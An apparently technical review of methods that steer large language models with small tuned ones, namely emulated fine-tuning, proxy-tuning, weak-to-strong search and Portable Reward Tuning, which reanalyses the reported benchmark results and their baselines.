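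The same problem affects the Falcon numbers. The −2.39 would mean almost one extra error in every response if the two tuned Falcon models differed by 0.4 errors per response, but one extra error in about eight responses if they differed by 0.05.

Mitchell and colleagues also ran Falcon at different precisions in the two directions. Down-scaling needed both the 180B base and chat models, which didn't fit together on eight A100 graphics processors at 16-bit precision, so they ran them in 8-bit. Up-scaling needed only the 180B base model, which they kept at 16-bit. They expect the lower precision to have had some effect on quality. Rounding errors in the two large models may not cancel when their log-probabilities are subtracted, which could partly explain the extra factual errors. Helpfulness still rose by about as much as in the other model families, so the lower precision clearly didn't ruin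 the shift.

The two measures are also not independent. The prompt for counting errors contained the response without the user's question, so a correct year of birth would count as error-free even if the user had asked for a city. A response that makes fewer claims also has fewer chances to be wrong. The helpfulness prompt instructed GPT-4 to give a very low number if there was any clear reason for dissatisfaction, and a factual error is such a reason. Some of the helpfulness gained by up-scaling may therefore reflect better accuracy, which the error count already measures.

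To check GPT-4's fact-checking, Mitchell and colleagues compared it with paid crowdworkers on whether each of 100 ELI5 responses from Falcon-40B-instruct contained any error. GPT-4 and the crowdworkers agreed on 61% of the responses. That is low, because GPT-4 found errors in about half the responses, and random guessing would have matched it about half the time. The researchers then examined 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them, with a standard error of 7.8 points.

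This suggests that GPT-4 was better than hurried crowdworkers, a modest standard. The researchers supplied the deciding labels themselves and don't report hiding from themselves which verdict was GPT-4's. For the helpfulness ratings, they relied on earlier studies of language models as judges, one of which was their own.

### Later tests in both directions

All of these models date from 2023, before developers commonly added reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published replication of emulated fine-tuning in both directions on newer models. In 2025, Hayase and colleagues tested a combination of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1, but only from small to large.

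The nearest later comparison uses a different mechanism. In *The Master Key Hypothesis*, Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) transfer a direction in a model's internal activations. They run a source model with and without some ability, such as step-by-step reasoning, and take the difference between the two sets of activations. They then convert this difference for the target model using a linear map fitted on both models' activations for the same questions. They add the result at every layer while the target generates text, without changing any weights.

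They found that small-to-large transfer usually gave larger gains. In Google's Gemma 2 family, a step-by-step reasoning direction from the 2B model raised the 9B model's accuracy by an average of 44.4 points on three sets of mathematics problems. A direction from the 9B model raised the 2B model's accuracy by 1.6 points. Simply asking the models to reason step by step had much the same effect, adding about 48 points for the 9B model and 2 for the 2B model. The 2B model apparently had little reasoning ability to bring out, regardless of which model the direction came from.

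Holding the target fixed gives a fairer comparison. With OLMo 2 7B as the target, a direction from the 1B model added an average of 24.9 points, and one from the 13B model added 15.2. Nearly all of that difference came from the arithmetic word problems, one of the three tests.

When the direction was computed from the difference between base and tuned models, the result depended on the data used. With a few examples from the same test, large-to-small transfer gained 4.3 points in Qwen3 and small-to-large gained 1.8. With many examples from a different mathematics dataset, large-to-small lost 0.5 points and small-to-large gained 6.4. In the Ministral 3 family, small-to-large did better with both kinds of data. Balasubramanian and colleagues tested only reasoning, so their results don't show whether the 2023 split between facts and helpfulness still holds.

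The difference between directions can also depend on the measure used. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports distilling a trait between models of 160M and 410M parameters, using sixteen pairs in each direction. Average transfer didn't differ significantly between the directions, but transfer relative to how strongly the receiving model showed the trait beforehand was stronger from large to small (p = 0.043).

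## Proxy-tuning: a 7B model steering a 70B model

In January 2024, three months after the paper on emulated fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues published the same small-to-large method under the name proxy-tuning. They tested whether it could replace tuning a large model, using standard benchmarks and three kinds of tuning, and also tried it on a model whose weights they couldn't access.

### The same sum without the reward

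In symbols, proxy-tuning is the three-model sum already described:

$$p = \text{softmax}\left(s_{\text{base}}^{\text{large}} + s_{\text{tuned}}^{\text{small}} - s_{\text{base}}^{\text{small}}\right)$$

Emulated fine-tuning uses log-probabilities where this formula uses logits, which makes no difference after softmax.

Liu and colleagues took the formula from *DExperts*, the earlier work on toxic text. *DExperts* doesn't derive the formula from an implicit reward, so it gives no particular reason to weight the shift by 1. They use that weight for simplicity.

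The terms can also be grouped as a correction to the small tuned model, much as in contrastive decoding:

$$s_{\text{tuned}}^{\text{small}} + \left(s_{\text{base}}^{\text{large}} - s_{\text{base}}^{\text{small}}\right)$$

This grouping makes the small tuned model the natural baseline, and measured against it the results look much less dramatic.

### Instruction tuning

In the main experiment, Llama-2 7B and its chat version steered the 13B and 70B base models. There were five measures:

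- **AlpacaFarm** has 805 open-ended instructions. GPT-4 judged whether each answer beat one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.
- **GSM** has 1,319 arithmetic word problems in its test set.
- **ToxiGen** prompts contain a list of hateful statements about a group of people. A classifier measures how often the model's continuation is toxic.
- **TruthfulQA** has 817 questions, many of which invite a common misconception. It comes in a multiple-choice version and an open version, in which two classifiers check that the answer is both true and informative.

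| Model | AlpacaFarm, % wins | GSM, % correct | ToxiGen, % toxic | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | TruthfulQA, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B chat | 82.5 | 23.0 | 0.0 | 55.9 | 81.3 |
| 13B base | 2.1 | 6.6 | 70.4 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| 13B proxy-tuned | 83.4 | 26.4 | 0.1 | 57.4 | 82.0 |
| 13B chat | 87.3 | 32.4 | 0.0 | 61.6 | 80.4 |
| 70B base | 3.7 | 9.6 | 67.4 | 42.3 | 53.9 |
| 70B proxy-tuned | 88.0 | 32.0 | 0.0 | 59.2 | 85.1 |
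| 70B chat | 90.4 | 51.8 | 0.0 | 68.3 | 79.6 |

Liu and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closed 91.1% of the gap between the base and chat models at 13B and 88.1% at 70B, averaged over the five measures. Their published scores give 91.8% and 87.3%, but the difference is too small to matter here.

### What the 88% consists of

The paper gives only the averages. The percentages below were calculated for this report from the paper's 70B scores, on a scale where the untuned 70B model is 0% and the 70B chat model is 100%.

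| Measure | 7B chat alone | 70B proxy-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 91% | 97% |
| GSM | 32% | 53% |
| ToxiGen | 100% | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 52% | 65% |
| TruthfulQA, open | 107% | 121% |
| Mean | 76% | 87% |

The 7B chat model alone closes about 76% of the gap, and adding the 70B base model closes another 11 percentage points. At 13B, the 7B chat model alone closes 87% of the gap and the combination closes 92%, a gain of less than 5 points.

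On the stricter scale of Mitchell and colleagues, which puts the small tuned model at zero, proxy-tuning scores 70% on AlpacaFarm, 31% on GSM and 27% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA. The scale doesn't work for the other two measures, because the 7B chat model already equals the 70B chat model on ToxiGen and beats it on open TruthfulQA. For the same reason, those two measures can't show much about transferring tuning between the models.

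The untuned models' scores were also artificially low. Liu and colleagues put no worked examples in the prompts because the Llama-2 chat models had trouble following their format. Chat models don't need examples, but a base model has little else to indicate what sort of answer to produce. When asked which famous actors started out on Broadway, the 13B base model introduced a list, then repeated the question followed by "Yahoo Answers" until it ran out of space. On a word problem about a woman selling duck eggs, it wrote "$16" with no working, while the proxy-tuned model worked through the steps and reached the right answer, $18.

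A 70B base model with a good prompt would have been a harder baseline to beat. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a carefully written prompt can bring a base model surprisingly close to instruction tuning, though such prompts are long and so add computation to every answer. When Hayase and colleagues gave the newer Llama 3.1 8B base model five worked examples, it solved 55.3% of GSM problems, against 9.6% for Llama-2 70B without examples. Some of that difference may well come from the newer model being better at arithmetic, but 9.6% very likely understates what the 70B model could do.

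The 121% on open TruthfulQA comes from more truthful answers. The proxy-tuned 70B model answered truthfully 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the 70B chat model, while the two gave informative answers about equally often. Liu and colleagues suggest that steering a model during generation may preserve knowledge that direct tuning damages.

I doubt this experiment shows it. The 7B chat model also beat the 70B chat model on this measure, and it presumably knows less. On the multiple-choice version, where a model has to pick the true answer, the proxy-tuned model scored 9 points below the directly tuned one. A simpler explanation is that the open-ended version rewards caution about dubious questions and the 7B chat model is especially cautious.

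The shift in this experiment reflected differences in prompting as well as tuning. The chat models received the question in Meta's chat format and, for TruthfulQA, instructions to be honest and not to share false information. The two base models received neither, so subtracting the small base model's outputs left the effect of the instructions in the shift. The 70B chat model had the same instructions, so the comparison with it is fair, but someone reproducing the method would need to get the prompts right as well as the arithmetic.

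### Code

For code, the small tuned model was CodeLlama-7B-Python, which Meta made by training Llama-2 7B further on general code and then on Python. This training is closer to extra pre-training than to instruction tuning, since the model learns a subject in depth. CodexEval is another name for HumanEval, and DS-1000 contains data-science problems from Stack Overflow. The scores estimate how often at least one of ten attempts passes the tests.

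| Model | CodexEval | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B code model | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| 13B base | 33.7 | 26.2 |
| 13B proxy-tuned | 65.7 | 42.8 |
| 13B code model | 78.6 | 56.9 |
| 70B base | 62.0 | 43.9 |
| 70B proxy-tuned | 70.7 | 50.6 |
| 70B code model | 89.2 | 67.6 |

Proxy-tuning improved on the base model in all four cases, but in three of them it did worse than the 7B code model alone, which also needs much less compute to run. The exception was the 70B combination on CodexEval, which scored 1.8 points higher than the 7B code model. The 70B combination closed 32% of the gap to the 70B code model on CodexEval and 28% on DS-1000, again calculated from the published scores. The 88% figure doesn't include these results.

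Liu and colleagues explain the failure with the regrouped formula. The combination equals the 7B code model plus the difference between a larger and a smaller general-purpose model, and they suggest that more general pre-training does not help a model that has already specialised. This explains why the combination did not improve better than it explains why the loss was so large, almost 11 points for the 13B combination on DS-1000. Perhaps neither base model knew enough about these problems for the difference between them to be useful, and adding it at full strength mostly made good predictions worse.

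Mitchell and colleagues had a better result on the same Python problems, but their small tuned model was a general chatbot and was worse at coding than the 70B base model. CodeLlama-7B, by contrast, solved more CodexEval problems than the untuned 70B model. Up-scaling seems to help when the large base model is better at the task than the small tuned model, and specialist training can easily make the small model the better one.

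### Tuning on a single task

In the third experiment, Liu and colleagues did the tuning themselves, so models of every size trained on the same data and the comparison is cleaner. They trained one set of models on about 88,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and another on the 7,473 training problems in GSM. They also tried LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources, freezing the model's weights and training small matrices added to each layer.

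| Model | TriviaQA | GSM |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, fully tuned | 55.8 | 40.6 |
| 13B base | 36.8 | 6.6 |
| 13B proxy-tuned | 55.9 | 43.9 |
| 13B, LoRA | 66.0 | 32.4 |
| 13B, fully tuned | 59.5 | 51.0 |
| 70B base | 45.2 | 9.6 |
| 70B proxy-tuned | 62.7 | 53.9 |
| 70B, LoRA | 75.3 | 63.0 |
| 70B, fully tuned | 63.1 | 67.9 |

On average, proxy-tuning closed 84.0% of the gap to full tuning at 13B and 86.9% at 70B. These figures are similar to those for instruction tuning, but the 70B result is more impressive because the 7B task model alone would close only 56% of the gap. The 70B base model therefore contributes 31 percentage points, compared with 11 for instruction tuning. The 13B base model contributes about 4.

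The combination also picked up the format of the training data from the small model. GSM solutions end with four hash signs and the final answer. An untuned model would hardly ever write this ending, but more than 99.7% of the proxy-tuned solutions had it. Correctly formatted solutions could still contain bad reasoning. On the duck-egg problem, the 13B combination used the right notation to subtract 28 eggs from 13, got 15, and answered $30.

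LoRA can outperform full tuning of the target model. On TriviaQA at 70B, proxy-tuning closed 98% of the gap to full tuning, but only 58% of the gap to LoRA. On GSM at 13B, proxy-tuning beat LoRA by 11.5 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that LoRA works well when tuning changes little, as with short trivia answers, and less well when the model has to learn a long and unusual format.

The main advantage of proxy-tuning over LoRA is faster training. On the same four GPUs, fully tuning the 7B model on TriviaQA took 30 hours, while training the 70B model with LoRA took 459. But generation with the proxy-tuned 70B model took about 1.5 times as long as with a directly tuned 70B model when the three models it combines ran one after another. In a pilot that ran them in parallel, generation took about as long as with the directly tuned model but needed three GPUs instead of one.

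The extra computation could instead be used to let the model retry. *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (2026) includes a preliminary comparison of the two approaches, with a tuned 0.6B model steering a 1.7B base model. Proxy-tuning did better than retrying on CruxEval, which tests whether a model can predict what short programs do, and worse on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The comparison covered a single configuration with very small models, so it is weak evidence about a 70B target.

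### Which tokens change

Liu and colleagues compared the 13B base model's next-token predictions with and without proxy-tuning for instruction following. The most likely next token changed at 17.3% of positions on AlpacaFarm, 13.5% on GSM, 18.0% on open TruthfulQA and 24.6% on ToxiGen. This fits the finding in *The Unlocking Spell* that a base model already ranks first most of the tokens a chat model chooses.

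Changes were most common at the start of an answer. Running the small models only there and letting the large base model finish would take less compute, but this had limited success because the base model tended to repeat itself endlessly.

"Tuning Language Models by Proxy" examines the equations in GSM solutions. In "16 − 3 = 13", choosing the left side takes reasoning, and the right side follows from it. The shift raised the chosen token's probability by an average of 0.131 on the left and 0.056 on the right. The paper concludes that the shift contributes more to formulating the steps than to stating facts. That may be true, but a base model is probably already confident about the right side, and a token with a probability of 0.95 can gain at most 0.05.

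On TruthfulQA, the ten words whose probability rose most were "Here", "Additionally", "There", "While", "several", "It", "provide", "respect", "common" and "personal". Typical contexts were "There is no scientific", "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide". These words are used to organise an answer, dispute a question or decline to answer it. The ranking included only words that occurred at least 100 times, so a name or date that the shift changed in a single answer could not appear.

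### Adjusting the strength

Proxy-tuning works without any settings, but one can multiply the shift by a number $\alpha$:

$$s_{\text{base}}^{\text{large}} + \alpha\left(s_{\text{tuned}}^{\text{small}} - s_{\text{base}}^{\text{small}}\right)$$

In the invented example about the capital of Australia, the probability of "What", which would begin another question, is 67% without the shift. Half the shift cuts it to 17%, the full shift to 2%, and double the shift to almost zero. Doubling the shift barely changes the odds between Canberra and Sydney, because tuning had raised both cities equally.

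Liu and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 2.0 on TruthfulQA. Truthfulness kept rising as $\alpha$ increased, while informativeness peaked at 0.4 and then fell, probably because a more strongly tuned model more often declines to answer. Users can therefore adjust $\alpha$ to partly control how cautious the model is. The result also supports the view that caution accounts for much of the 121%.

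*ProxyThinker* (2025) applies the same formula to models that reason about images. Any value from 0.1 to 1.0 improved noticeably on the base model. Choosing the best value instead of the default raised accuracy from 39.2% to 40.3% on one mathematics test and from 55.1% to 57.2% on another. As the value neared 1.5, performance approached that of the small tuned model.

The weight can instead be applied to the difference between the large model and the small untuned one, where it controls how much the large model contributes. Mitchell and colleagues raised this weight above 1 to improve accuracy. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) uses a weight of 0.8 and includes the difference while training the small model. It warns that too high a weight can make the small model rely on the large one and absorb its errors instead of learning from the training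 data, and it recommends using the same weight in training and generation.

### Models with private weights

Since proxy-tuning only needs a model's predictions, Liu and colleagues tried it on GPT-3.5, whose weights are private. They wanted to update the model's knowledge, since OpenAI gave September 2021 as the end of its training data. They tested it on RealtimeQA, a set of 3,531 multiple-choice questions about news from June 2022 to December 2023.

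OpenAI's interface showed log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. It also always began a new reply, so it couldn't continue text that the combination had partly written, and proxy-tuning couldn't generate anything longer than one token. Multiple-choice questions avoided both limits because only the tokens A, B, C and D mattered. Liu and colleagues added the small models' shift to the log-probabilities of those four and took the highest, leaving out the 1.8% of questions for which none of the four was among the top five.

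The small tuned model was Llama-2 7B trained on news articles, which raised its accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%. Adding the shift between the untuned and tuned 7B models raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%. This gain is statistically significant, even though both small models were far less accurate than GPT-3.5 on the task. Here the shift supplied facts rather than a style of answering.

The gain was still only about a quarter of the 8.8 points that the same training gave the small model, and the conditions were rather favourable. To save computation, Liu and colleagues trained only on articles they had found by searching for each test question, ten per question. A developer updating a model for general use wouldn't know the questions in advance and would have to train on recent text of all kinds.

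Some providers let users add a fixed number to a token's logit throughout generation, which avoids running three models at every token. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*. They generated answers with a model, checked which were correct, and used the results to estimate one number for each of roughly 128,000 tokens. They derived the method from the same KL-penalised objective as emulated fine-tuning. The ideal correction depends on the text so far, so a fixed list can match it only if each token needs the same correction in every context.

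In tests on models with public weights, the fixed list raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score from 30.3% to 33.1% on the MATH benchmark and from 33.9% to 34.8% on GSM, though the GSM gain is well within the margin of error. The list mainly promoted mathematical formatting, digits and a phrase for stopping, and reinforcement learning with LoRA did better. A fixed list can make a model more likely to finish neatly, but it can't help the model choose the next step of a calculation. Proxy-tuning might, because the small models compute a new shift for every token from the text so far.

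### Models with different vocabularies

The Llama-2 and CodeLlama models share a vocabulary, but many other pairs of models don't. One workaround is to match tokens with similar spellings, but Hayase and colleagues point out that this can distort the predictions. They instead make every model predict the next byte, the unit in which computers store text (an English letter takes one byte). Any two models can then share a vocabulary made up of the 256 possible bytes.

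When converting the predictions, splitting the text so far into tokens and looking up the probabilities of the next token can be misleading. For example, after "Hello wor", OLMo 2 1B gives "ld" a probability of only 0.05%, because it learned "world" as a single token and had never seen it split this way. After "Hello" alone, it gives "world" a probability of 3%.

Hayase and colleagues therefore consider every normal way of dividing the text into tokens, including those whose last token runs past the end of the text, as "world" does here. They add up the probabilities of the divisions that have the same next byte. Only the last few tokens are in doubt, so there are few divisions to check. The result matches the original model's predictions except for a very small probability that the model places on abnormal divisions.

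Steering the Llama 3.1 8B base model with the OLMo 2 1B pair gave these results:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B base | OLMo 2 1B Instruct | Proxy-tuned Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, % wins | 0.88 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM, % correct | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU, % correct | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

On AlpacaEval 2, another test of open-ended instructions, the combination only matched the 1B model. The MMLU result again has a low baseline. The questions have four options, so 27.8% is barely better than guessing, and the base model was given no worked examples.

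The GSM result is the most convincing evidence for proxy-tuning in either paper. All three systems received five worked examples, so the base model could give the expected kind of answer, and it already scored slightly higher than the small tuned model. The combination beat both by more than 20 points. Hayase and colleagues don't report results for a directly tuned Llama 3.1 8B under the same conditions, so we can't tell how far the combination closed the gap with direct tuning.

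Generating byte by byte is slow because the model runs once for each byte instead of once for each token. With Llama 3.1 8B alone, 512 bytes of text took 13.7 seconds instead of 2.85, and proxy-tuning needs two more models. The software works with the tokenizers of Llama 3, Qwen, DeepSeek and OLMo, among others, but not with those of Llama 2, Gemma or Kimi K2.

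## Searching over continuations with small models' scores

Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning both choose one token at a time, although the formula behind them applies to whole answers. Scoring whole answers instead can produce different text, because a token that looks harmless may lead the large model to a bad answer. Search methods address this by sampling several continuations from the large model and keeping those that the small models score highly, which requires generating more text.

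### What token-by-token reweighting misses

Suppose an answer has two tokens. The first is *a* or *b*, and every model gives each a probability of 0.5. The second is a good or a bad ending. The large base model gives the good ending a probability of 0.9 after *a* and 0.1 after *b*. The small base model gives it 0.5 after either, and the small tuned model gives it 0.9. The ratio of the small tuned model's probability to the small base model's is therefore 1.8 for a good ending and 0.2 for a bad one.

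| Answer | Large base | Small pair's ratio | Whole-answer formula | Token by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, good | 0.45 | 1.8 | 0.81 | 0.494 |
| *a*, bad | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| *b*, good | 0.05 | 1.8 | 0.09 | 0.250 |
| *b*, bad | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.250 |

The whole-answer formula gives *a* a probability of 0.82 and a good ending a probability of 0.90. Adjusting the probabilities token by token leaves *a* at 0.50, because tuning didn't change the small model's probabilities for the first token. A good ending then has a probability of 0.99 after *a* but only 0.50 after *b*, or about 0.74 overall.

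*Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts* (Tan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) derives the missing factor for a closely related formula and calls it the "future correction". For each possible next token, the correction is the sum, over every continuation, of the large model's probability for that continuation times its reweighting ratio. In the example, this is 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.64 after *a* and 0.36 after *b*. Multiplying each 0.5 by its correction gives the right probabilities, 0.82 and 0.18. Real text has far too many continuations to compute the correction exactly.

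When all the models are the same size, the correction is 1 for every token, so the error comes from swapping in a different base model. The small pair's ratio for a token reflects how the small model would continue after that token, but the large model generates the actual continuation.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, found a similar gap in real text. They prompted GPT-2 with "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the resulting probabilities to look for physicists who were also authors. Multiplying token by token gave too much weight to "a great guy", since "a" is a likely next word after both prompts, and too little to "Carl Sagan". As a check, they scored 200 completions under the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". Those scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the products of whole-completion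 probabilities, but only 0.090 with the token-by-token products. The experiment combined two prompts to one model rather than applying a fine-tuning shift, so it shows only that the gap can be large.

### Weak-to-strong search

*Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, May 2024) proposes using the small pair only to score text that the large model has already generated. Its algorithm, chunk-level beam search, has three settings: the number of partial answers it keeps (*W*), the number of continuations it samples from each (*K*), and the length of each continuation in tokens (*L*).

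1. The large model, with its weights frozen, samples *K* continuations of *L* tokens from each of the *W* partial answers.
2. The small tuned and untuned models each compute the log-probability of all *W* × *K* results, from the start of the answer.
3. The program subtracts the untuned model's log-probability from the tuned model's, keeps the *W* results with the largest difference, and repeats.
4. When all the surviving answers are complete, it returns the one with the highest score.

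If the search keeps only one partial answer at a time and chunk length is unlimited, it becomes best-of-*N* sampling, in which the large model generates *N* full answers and the program picks the best. Shorter chunks let the program drop a bad answer early.

The search doesn't need the large model's logits. The large model's probabilities still affect the result, because an answer it assigns low probability will rarely be among the samples. The small models can split the sampled text into their own tokens, so the vocabularies don't have to match. The method therefore works with a closed model that returns only text.

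In the two-token example, sampling four complete answers and keeping the best gives a good ending 94% of the time, compared with the formula's 90%, and more samples would raise this further. Zhou and colleagues warn that strong steering of this kind can over-optimise the score and move the text too far from what the large model would normally produce.

### Why a partial score predicts the final one

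Scoring half an answer is risky if the reward depends on the whole. Search methods often need a separately trained value function, which predicts the final reward from the text so far. Zhou and colleagues avoid this with a result from reinforcement learning. If the tuned model is optimal for its reward, then for an unfinished answer $y'$

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y'|x)}{\pi_{\text{untuned}}(y'|x)} = V(x, y') - V(x)$$

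Here $V(x,y')$ is the expected reward if the tuned model finished the answer, minus the KL penalty it would still incur. Each token's log-ratio equals the change it causes in this value, so the intermediate values cancel in the sum. $V(x)$ is the same for every candidate, so ranking unfinished answers by their summed log-ratios also ranks them by $V(x,y')$. For a finished answer, the actual reward replaces $V(x,y')$.

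The search can fail because $V$ assumes the small tuned model will write the rest. In the example, that model ends well 90% of the time after either token, so *a* and *b* have the same value and the same score. A search that samples four one-token chunks at each step and keeps only one has no basis for choosing between them. It reaches a good ending 67% of the time, less often than token-by-token reweighting. Chunks of two tokens avoid the problem because the small pair then scores the endings that the large model produced.

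### Steering with a 124M model

Zhou and colleagues first used two versions of the 124M-parameter GPT-2 to steer GPT-2 models of 774M and 1.5B parameters, Llama-2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The tasks were to continue film reviews positively and to summarise Reddit posts. They used a trained scoring model instead of human judgement to produce the preference data for tuning and to evaluate the results. The "untuned" small model had already had supervised tuning on the task, and the tuned one had then also gone through DPO, so the difference between them reflected only preference tuning.

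The search kept four partial answers and sampled four five-token continuations of each. Best-of-*N* sampled 16 complete answers to match the search's computation. Emulated fine-tuning generated only one answer, but used the best of five strengths for the shift.

On summaries, the search beat both methods by a wide margin and nearly matched direct tuning of the large models. On film reviews, emulated fine-tuning with the shift multiplied by four did better than the search on the two GPT-2 targets, the only ones that shared the small models' vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues suggest that changing single words, such as "hate" to "love", is enough to make a review positive, whereas improving a summary requires changing longer stretches of text.

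Their tests of the settings fit this explanation. With 16 continuations per step, keeping only the top partial answer worked best for reviews, while keeping eight worked best for summaries. Reviews also did best with short chunks, and summaries with medium-length ones.

### Instruction following, including a closed model

The second experiment used AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compared each answer with one of its own, and the win rates below are corrected for length because judges tend to favour long answers. Zhou and colleagues used two public 7B pairs, Zephyr and Tulu 2, each a model before and after DPO. The tuned Zephyr model won 13.2% of comparisons and the tuned Tulu model 9.5%. Developers had already tuned the target models to follow instructions, and most of them were much stronger than these two.

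| Target | Alone | Emulated, Zephyr | Best-of-*N*, Zephyr | Search, Zephyr | Emulated, Tulu | Best-of-*N*, Tulu | Search, Tulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B chat | 10.1 | 9.1 | 13.1 | 13.7 | 10.1 | 11.6 | 13.2 |
| Llama-2 70B chat | 16.2 | 15.5 | 17.6 | 19.1 | 16.6 | 16.7 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.9 | – | 25.4 | 27.2 | – | 22.4 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.4 | – | 36.6 | 37.9 | – | 36.0 | 39.1 |
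| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 16.0 | – | 19.6 | 20.1 | – | 18.6 | 19.8 |

The search improved every target by 2.9 to 4.7 points. The Tulu pair's gain on Llama 3 70B is surprising because DPO had raised the 7B Tulu model's own win rate by only 0.4 points. Apparently, a pair of small models can usefully rank a stronger model's answers even if it can't write answers that good.

Best-of-*N* accounts for about half of the average gain, and the rest comes from choosing during generation. For GPT-3.5, the search beats best-of-*N* by only 0.5 points with Zephyr and 1.2 with Tulu. If each comparison is counted as a plain win or loss, a 20% win rate over 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so these differences hardly support Zhou and colleagues' description of the search as significantly better on this model. However, the search did better than best-of-*N* in all ten combinations of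 target and pair.

Nobody outside the original teams could repeat the Zephyr or Tulu training exactly on the larger models, so there are no directly tuned versions to compare with, and the share of the gap closed can't be calculated. These experiments also transferred the effects of preference tuning to models that could already follow instructions. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether the search works when the untuned model in the pair is a base model, and whether it helps on tasks with a correct answer.

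*W2S-AlignTree* (2025) replaces the beam with Monte Carlo tree search, which can return to a branch it passed over earlier. In its experiments, Qwen2.5-0.5B and its instruction-tuned version guided 7B and 8B models from the Llama, Qwen and Tulu families. Scores from two reward models rose for both base and instruction-tuned targets, even with guides less than a tenth of the target's size.

### Cost and comparisons at equal compute

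The search in the table generated 16 continuations at a time for the 7B and 8B targets and four for the others. Each continuation passes through the large model and both small ones, so the search needs 16 or four times the computation of emulated fine-tuning for an answer of the same length. The delay grows less than that because the continuations run in parallel.

With a closed model, the customer also pays for the discarded text. The provider's interface didn't store text between requests, so Zhou and colleagues had to resend the answer so far to get each new chunk. They therefore used 100-token chunks for GPT-3.5, compared with 30-token chunks for the open models.

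Extra search doesn't help much without a useful score. Ordinary beam search, which ranks text by the large model's own probabilities, changed win rates on the four Llama models by −1.0 to +0.5 points. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) likewise reports that adding beams doesn't always improve the text, and that its own decoding method beat standard beam search at every beam width.

Tan and colleagues ran a closer test of equal compute. They run one model under two prompts, one announcing excellent reasoning and the other wrong reasoning, and add the difference to the model's ordinary log-probability. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, they compared 16 candidates scored this way with 24 candidates ranked by ordinary probability. The better of their two settings scored higher than the ordinary search for all four models, by 1.0 to 8.9 percentage points. On the two models they timed,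 the ordinary search took 1.1 and 1.4 times as long as the contrastive one. So the contrast helped more than extra search did, although choosing the better setting afterwards slightly inflates its advantage.

Accuracy peaked with chunks of 32 tokens. Shorter chunks gave too little text to judge, and longer ones left too few chances to switch continuations. Tan and colleagues also prove that scoring *K* tokens at a time lowers an upper bound on the error by a factor of about *K* compared with scoring single tokens. For a 512-token answer in 32-token chunks, however, the bound is 3,840 times the largest scaled reward for a token. This error is a distance between distributions that cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when the scaled rewards are tiny.

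How samples are divided across an answer may matter as well as their total number. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) keeps the total fixed and can use more samples on the first blocks, on the grounds that the opening often determines whether the rest is harmful. Liu and colleagues similarly found that proxy-tuning changes the most tokens near the start.

None of these studies compares search with token-level reweighting using the same tuned/untuned pair and the same amount of computation, and no other study seems to have done so as of October 2026. A fair comparison would involve generating 16 answers by emulated fine-tuning and keeping the one the small pair scores highest.

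Token-level guidance can also do well without search. In *LLMdoctor* (2026), a 7B model trained to guide larger ones steered the 70B Tulu 2 model to a win rate of 82.5%, compared with 82.0% for the same 70B model tuned directly with DPO. Both win rates were measured against a 7B model, so they partly reflect the target's larger size. The similar results still suggest that a model trained specifically to guide others may avoid much of the loss from working token by token.

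### Portable Reward Tuning

Search increases the cost of each answer. Portable Reward Tuning, the single-network method of Chijiwa and colleagues, reduces the cost of each token while keeping accuracy comparable to emulated fine-tuning. If the network gives each possible next token $y$ a reward $r_\theta(x,y)$, the combined model during training is

$$\pi_\theta(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z_\theta(x)}\,\pi_{\text{base}}^{\text{small}}(y|x)\,e^{r_\theta(x,y)}$$

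Minimising the fine-tuning loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y^*|x)$, where $y^*$ is the correct next token, is equivalent to maximising

$$r_\theta(x,y^*) - \log Z_\theta(x)$$

$Z_\theta(x)$ is the average of $e^{r_\theta}$ over the base model's predictions, so training raises the correct token's reward relative to the other tokens the base model might predict. For example, if the base model gives the correct token a probability of 20%, multiplying its odds by four raises that to 50% and cuts the loss from 1.61 to 0.69. If the base model already gives the token 99%, the network has almost nothing to learn from it.

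The method still works token by token when a larger base model is swapped in, so it has the same flaw as emulated fine-tuning. The network also can't simply replace the pair of small models in weak-to-strong search. Adding a constant to every token's reward at one position doesn't change the probabilities after softmax, but it would change the total score of a chunk. Removing such constants requires calculating $Z_\theta$, which needs the small base model again.

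Chijiwa and colleagues trained networks on Tulu v2, a large set of instructions and answers, starting each network from the weights of its small base model. They tested the networks on larger models in the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families, and used one trained with Qwen2-0.5B on the newer Qwen2.5 models. On one word problem, Llama 3 8B alone answered only "18". With a network trained from the 1B Llama 3.2, it wrote out the steps and got the right answer, 21.

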